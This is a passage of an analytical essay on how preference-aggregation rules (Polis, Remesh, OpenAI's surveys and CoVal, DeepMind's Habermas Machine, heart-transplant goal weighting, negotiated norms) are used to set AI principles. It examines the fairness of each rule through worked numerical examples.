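Q scores higher than P, although P has 330 more supporters. The group sizes are the same for every statement, so we can rank the statements by multiplying the number of supporters in one group by the number in the other. This gives 810 × 20 = 16,200 for P and 450 × 50 = 22,500 for Q. One more supporter in the small group would raise P's score by 5 per cent, while one more in the large group would raise it by about 0.12 per cent. A member of the small group therefore has about 40 times as much influence on P's score as a member of the large group, and nine times as much on Q's.

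The score is still anonymous. If two people swap all their votes, they also swap places on the map and therefore swap groups, so every statement keeps its score. But the score violates the stronger Principle of Impartiality. Suppose another statement has 780 supporters in the large group and 50 in the small one. It has 830 supporters in total, the same as P, but scores 0.43. If we assign a utility of 1 to each supporter and 0 to everyone else, the two statements have the same levels of utility and differ only in who receives them.

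The score also conflicts with the utilitarian reading of equal concern, on which an equal gain counts equally whoever gets it. With the same utilities, P has a total of 830 and Q has 500. The score gives the small group more influence whether or not it cares more. This weakens the defence that votes don't show how much anyone has at stake and that the small group may care more.

The score also does not reliably favour the worse off. It favours groups in which a statement has few supporters, and these could be the richest people in the sample. A better defence of the score is that it stops a large group from winning every vote, as persons 1 and 2 do against person 3 under majority rule.

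However, that protection depends on how the algorithm divides people into groups. Suppose it divides the large group into two groups of 450, with the same agreement rates in each half. P then scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 and Q scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so P now ranks higher, although nobody has changed a vote. A minority inside a group gets little protection. If 90 of the 900 reject a statement that everyone else in their group supports, the group's agreement rate is still 90 per cent. As with the Borda count, changing votes on a third statement can also reverse the order of two others, in this case because the groups depend on votes on every statement.

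Missing votes cause another difficulty. The average participant in Anthropic's exercise voted on 34 statements, so most participants did not vote on most statements. The Computational Democracy Project suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes in each group, so that the estimated agreement rate is one half before anyone votes. If 90 per cent of the large group supports a statement that nobody in the small group has seen, the statement scores about 0.45, more than any statement in the table.

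Remesh, another deliberation platform, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, which applies maximin to groups. It ranks S above R, the reverse of the Polis ranking. Because Remesh typically uses groups chosen in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, its scoring violates anonymity. For example, if a supporter of P in the large group swaps votes with an opponent in the small group, P's lowest rate rises from 20 to 21 per cent.

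Both platforms score statements one at a time, so a constitution made up of popular statements may contain nothing that reflects what a particular person cares about. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) therefore measures how well a whole selection of statements represents individuals and, separately, political groups.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked about 1,000 people to judge example responses rather than write rules. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects on which people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices.

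OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The comparison depends on how the model interprets the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently.

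The company used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. If this measure of closeness counts each comparison equally, the method works much like Kemeny's rule, which minimises disagreements and ignores how much people have at stake. In the second method, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported those changes.

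OpenAI's internal reviewers, rather than either method, made the final decisions. They weighed the proposals against the company's safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual examples don't reveal, such as mass political manipulation. They adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company gives no formula for this step, and says that public input is less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. Public input is also only one of several sources of ideas. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text.

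One reason to leave the last step to staff is that participants judged one prompt at a time, and a response that seems harmless once could do damage if a model gave it to millions of people. But the staff work for the company that sells the model. Without a stated rule, outsiders can't tell whether they rejected a proposal because it would have harmed someone or because it was inconvenient.

A follow-up project used more explicit rules. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, analysed criteria that the same participants had rated from −10 to 10, where a negative rating meant that a response should avoid something. Participants could also add criteria of their own. When a response meets a criterion, its score changes by

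(average rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the researchers add up these amounts and divide by the highest achievable score. This comes closer to adding utilities than the Polis score does, because it takes account of how strongly people feel. But it assumes that a rating of 8 means the same thing from everyone, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

The scoring formula also gives extra influence to people who do the additional work of writing criteria, much as annotators who supply more labels get more influence. Only the author of a new criterion rated it, so a single rating of 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10. A criterion that sixteen people give an average of 4 contributes only 4 × 2 = 8, although their ratings add up to 64.

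Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt and drops any that conflict. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary, while others wanted an explanation of the Islamic context. The short version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects participants' dominant views. An average rating also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, it has the same average as a criterion that nobody cares about.

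To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched about 75 per cent of the pairwise comparisons in the group's overall ranking. But the researchers made that ranking by averaging each response's position across participants, which is equivalent to the Borda count. The test therefore shows that the two methods often agree, but it doesn't show that either one gives people equal concern. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores mainly as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating them as an objective measure of quality.

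### Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new statements that a group might agree on. Its developers tested it on groups discussing public policy, but the same method could draft an AI system's principles. Participants write their opinions, and a language model uses them to draft several group statements. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule based on majority comparisons combines the predicted rankings. Participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

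Writing new options can help more than choosing a better rule. If the only options are A and D, which give three people utilities of (60, 60, 5) and (35, 35, 100), someone has to lose heavily, but a new draft might offer B (52, 52, 52). The voting rule could still reject B, since two of the three people prefer A. If the model predicts unusual opinions less accurately, people who hold them also have less influence on the result.

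### Averaging views on heart transplants

Stakeholders can also help set the goals of a system that allocates scarce resources. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for donor hearts in the United States in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare results for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity, whereas earlier studies often asked which of two patients should have priority. They argue that people should choose the goals and leave an algorithm to work out which patients to prioritise.

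Participants answered about 40 questions on average. The algorithm used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each goal, assuming that a result's utility is a weighted sum of how well it meets the goals. The researchers then combined these utilities to maximise total welfare. Because the utilities are weighted sums, adding them ranks policies in the same order as using the average of everyone's weights.

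The answers don't determine the unit of each person's utility, so the researchers scale each person's weights to add up to 1. This assumes that improving all the goals by one unit each is worth the same to everyone. Like relative utilitarianism, this scaling gives the same total influence to someone who cares passionately about transplant policy and someone who hardly cares.

The scale used for people's weights can change which policy looks better after averaging. Suppose each person's weights add up to 1. Ann cares only about survival, so her weights on survival and equity are 1 and 0, while Bob's are 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so survival counts three times as much as equity. If we instead make the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, Bob's weights become about 0.71 each, and survival counts only about 2.4 times as much. A policy that gives up one unit of survival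 for 2.7 units of equity would be worse on the first scale and better on the second. Zilberstein and colleagues use both scales in their algorithm and correctly call them equivalent for one person's preferences, but averaging across people can give different results on each scale.

The average even depends on the units. If we measured equity in units twice as large and scaled the weights to add up to 1 again, Bob's weights would become 1/3 for survival and 2/3 for equity. In the original units, survival would then count four times as much as equity in the average, instead of three times.

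The researchers used the combined utilities to compare each policy with the best result possible with advance knowledge of which patients and hearts would arrive. The current US policy achieved 66 per cent of that value, and their optimised policy achieved 95 per cent. These figures measure how well each policy serves the combined goals, not whether averaging was the right way to combine them. But the optimised policy also did better than the current one on nearly every goal separately, and to that extent the case for changing the policy doesn't depend on how we scale the weights.

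The study's relation to individualism is less clear, because its utilities represent participants' views about how the system should treat patients, not how well the participants' own lives go. If most participants cared little about patients in remote areas, those patients would count for less, just as prejudice can affect the weights in Mori's rule.

### Norms that people could agree on

Perhaps developers shouldn't aggregate preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms.

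Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences on the spot, from reasons and values that vary with the context. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two responses is applying a particular standard, and may not think that response is better overall. If a developer pools such choices as if they were utilities, the result may not correspond to anyone's welfare, or to what people would find acceptable on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that maximising aggregate preferences is computationally intractable and gives people a reason to misreport what they want.

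Because people use AI for many purposes and have different values, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems, each with its own agreed norms, rather than one powerful system serving the combined preferences of humanity. People can accept the same norm for different reasons, as when a believer and an atheist both want a homework tutor to stay neutral about religion. As in Scanlon's contractualism, the aim is to justify a system's conduct to each person.

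This objection is strong against treating annotators' choices as a measure of how well people's lives go, but less convincing as a way to avoid aggregation. Suppose A, B, C and D are norms for moderating a shared forum. If agreement requires unanimity, the existing norm stays in place, however unfair it is, because any change makes somebody worse off. If people bargain, a strong fallback position could let person 3 secure D, as it can under the Nash product. If we ask which norm people could reasonably accept, we have to compare their objections, and the choice between B and D again depends on whether objections from the badly off get extra weight.

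Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject all such comparisons, since their suggested alternatives include prioritarian and egalitarian ways of eliciting people's judgements about norms. The dispute is therefore partly about what to aggregate. Asking people which norms they could accept may well give better information than asking which response they prefer, but the developer still has to decide what to do when people's answers differ.

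As with personal models, using many systems with separate norms reduces the conflict only if each system mainly affects the people who agreed to its norms. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system holds users' attention, as its operator wants, but makes society more polarised. The operator and the users might both have agreed to the system's norms, but the polarisation also affects people who did not.

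Korinek and Balwit use social welfare functions, a type of aggregation rule, as an ideal benchmark for social alignment. They accept that we can't fully apply this ideal in practice, but think we can still rank some options. This suggests a more modest role for aggregation, as a check on norms that people have negotiated. A developer could check whether a norm imposes large losses on anyone left out of the negotiation. This would still require comparisons between people, but often only rough ones.

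Defenders of agreed norms can also appeal to the fairness of the process. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's suggestion that people may accept principles they disagree with if a fair procedure produced them. A developer can find out whether people accept the principles by showing them the final text. OpenAI says it did not check its final proposals with the people it surveyed.
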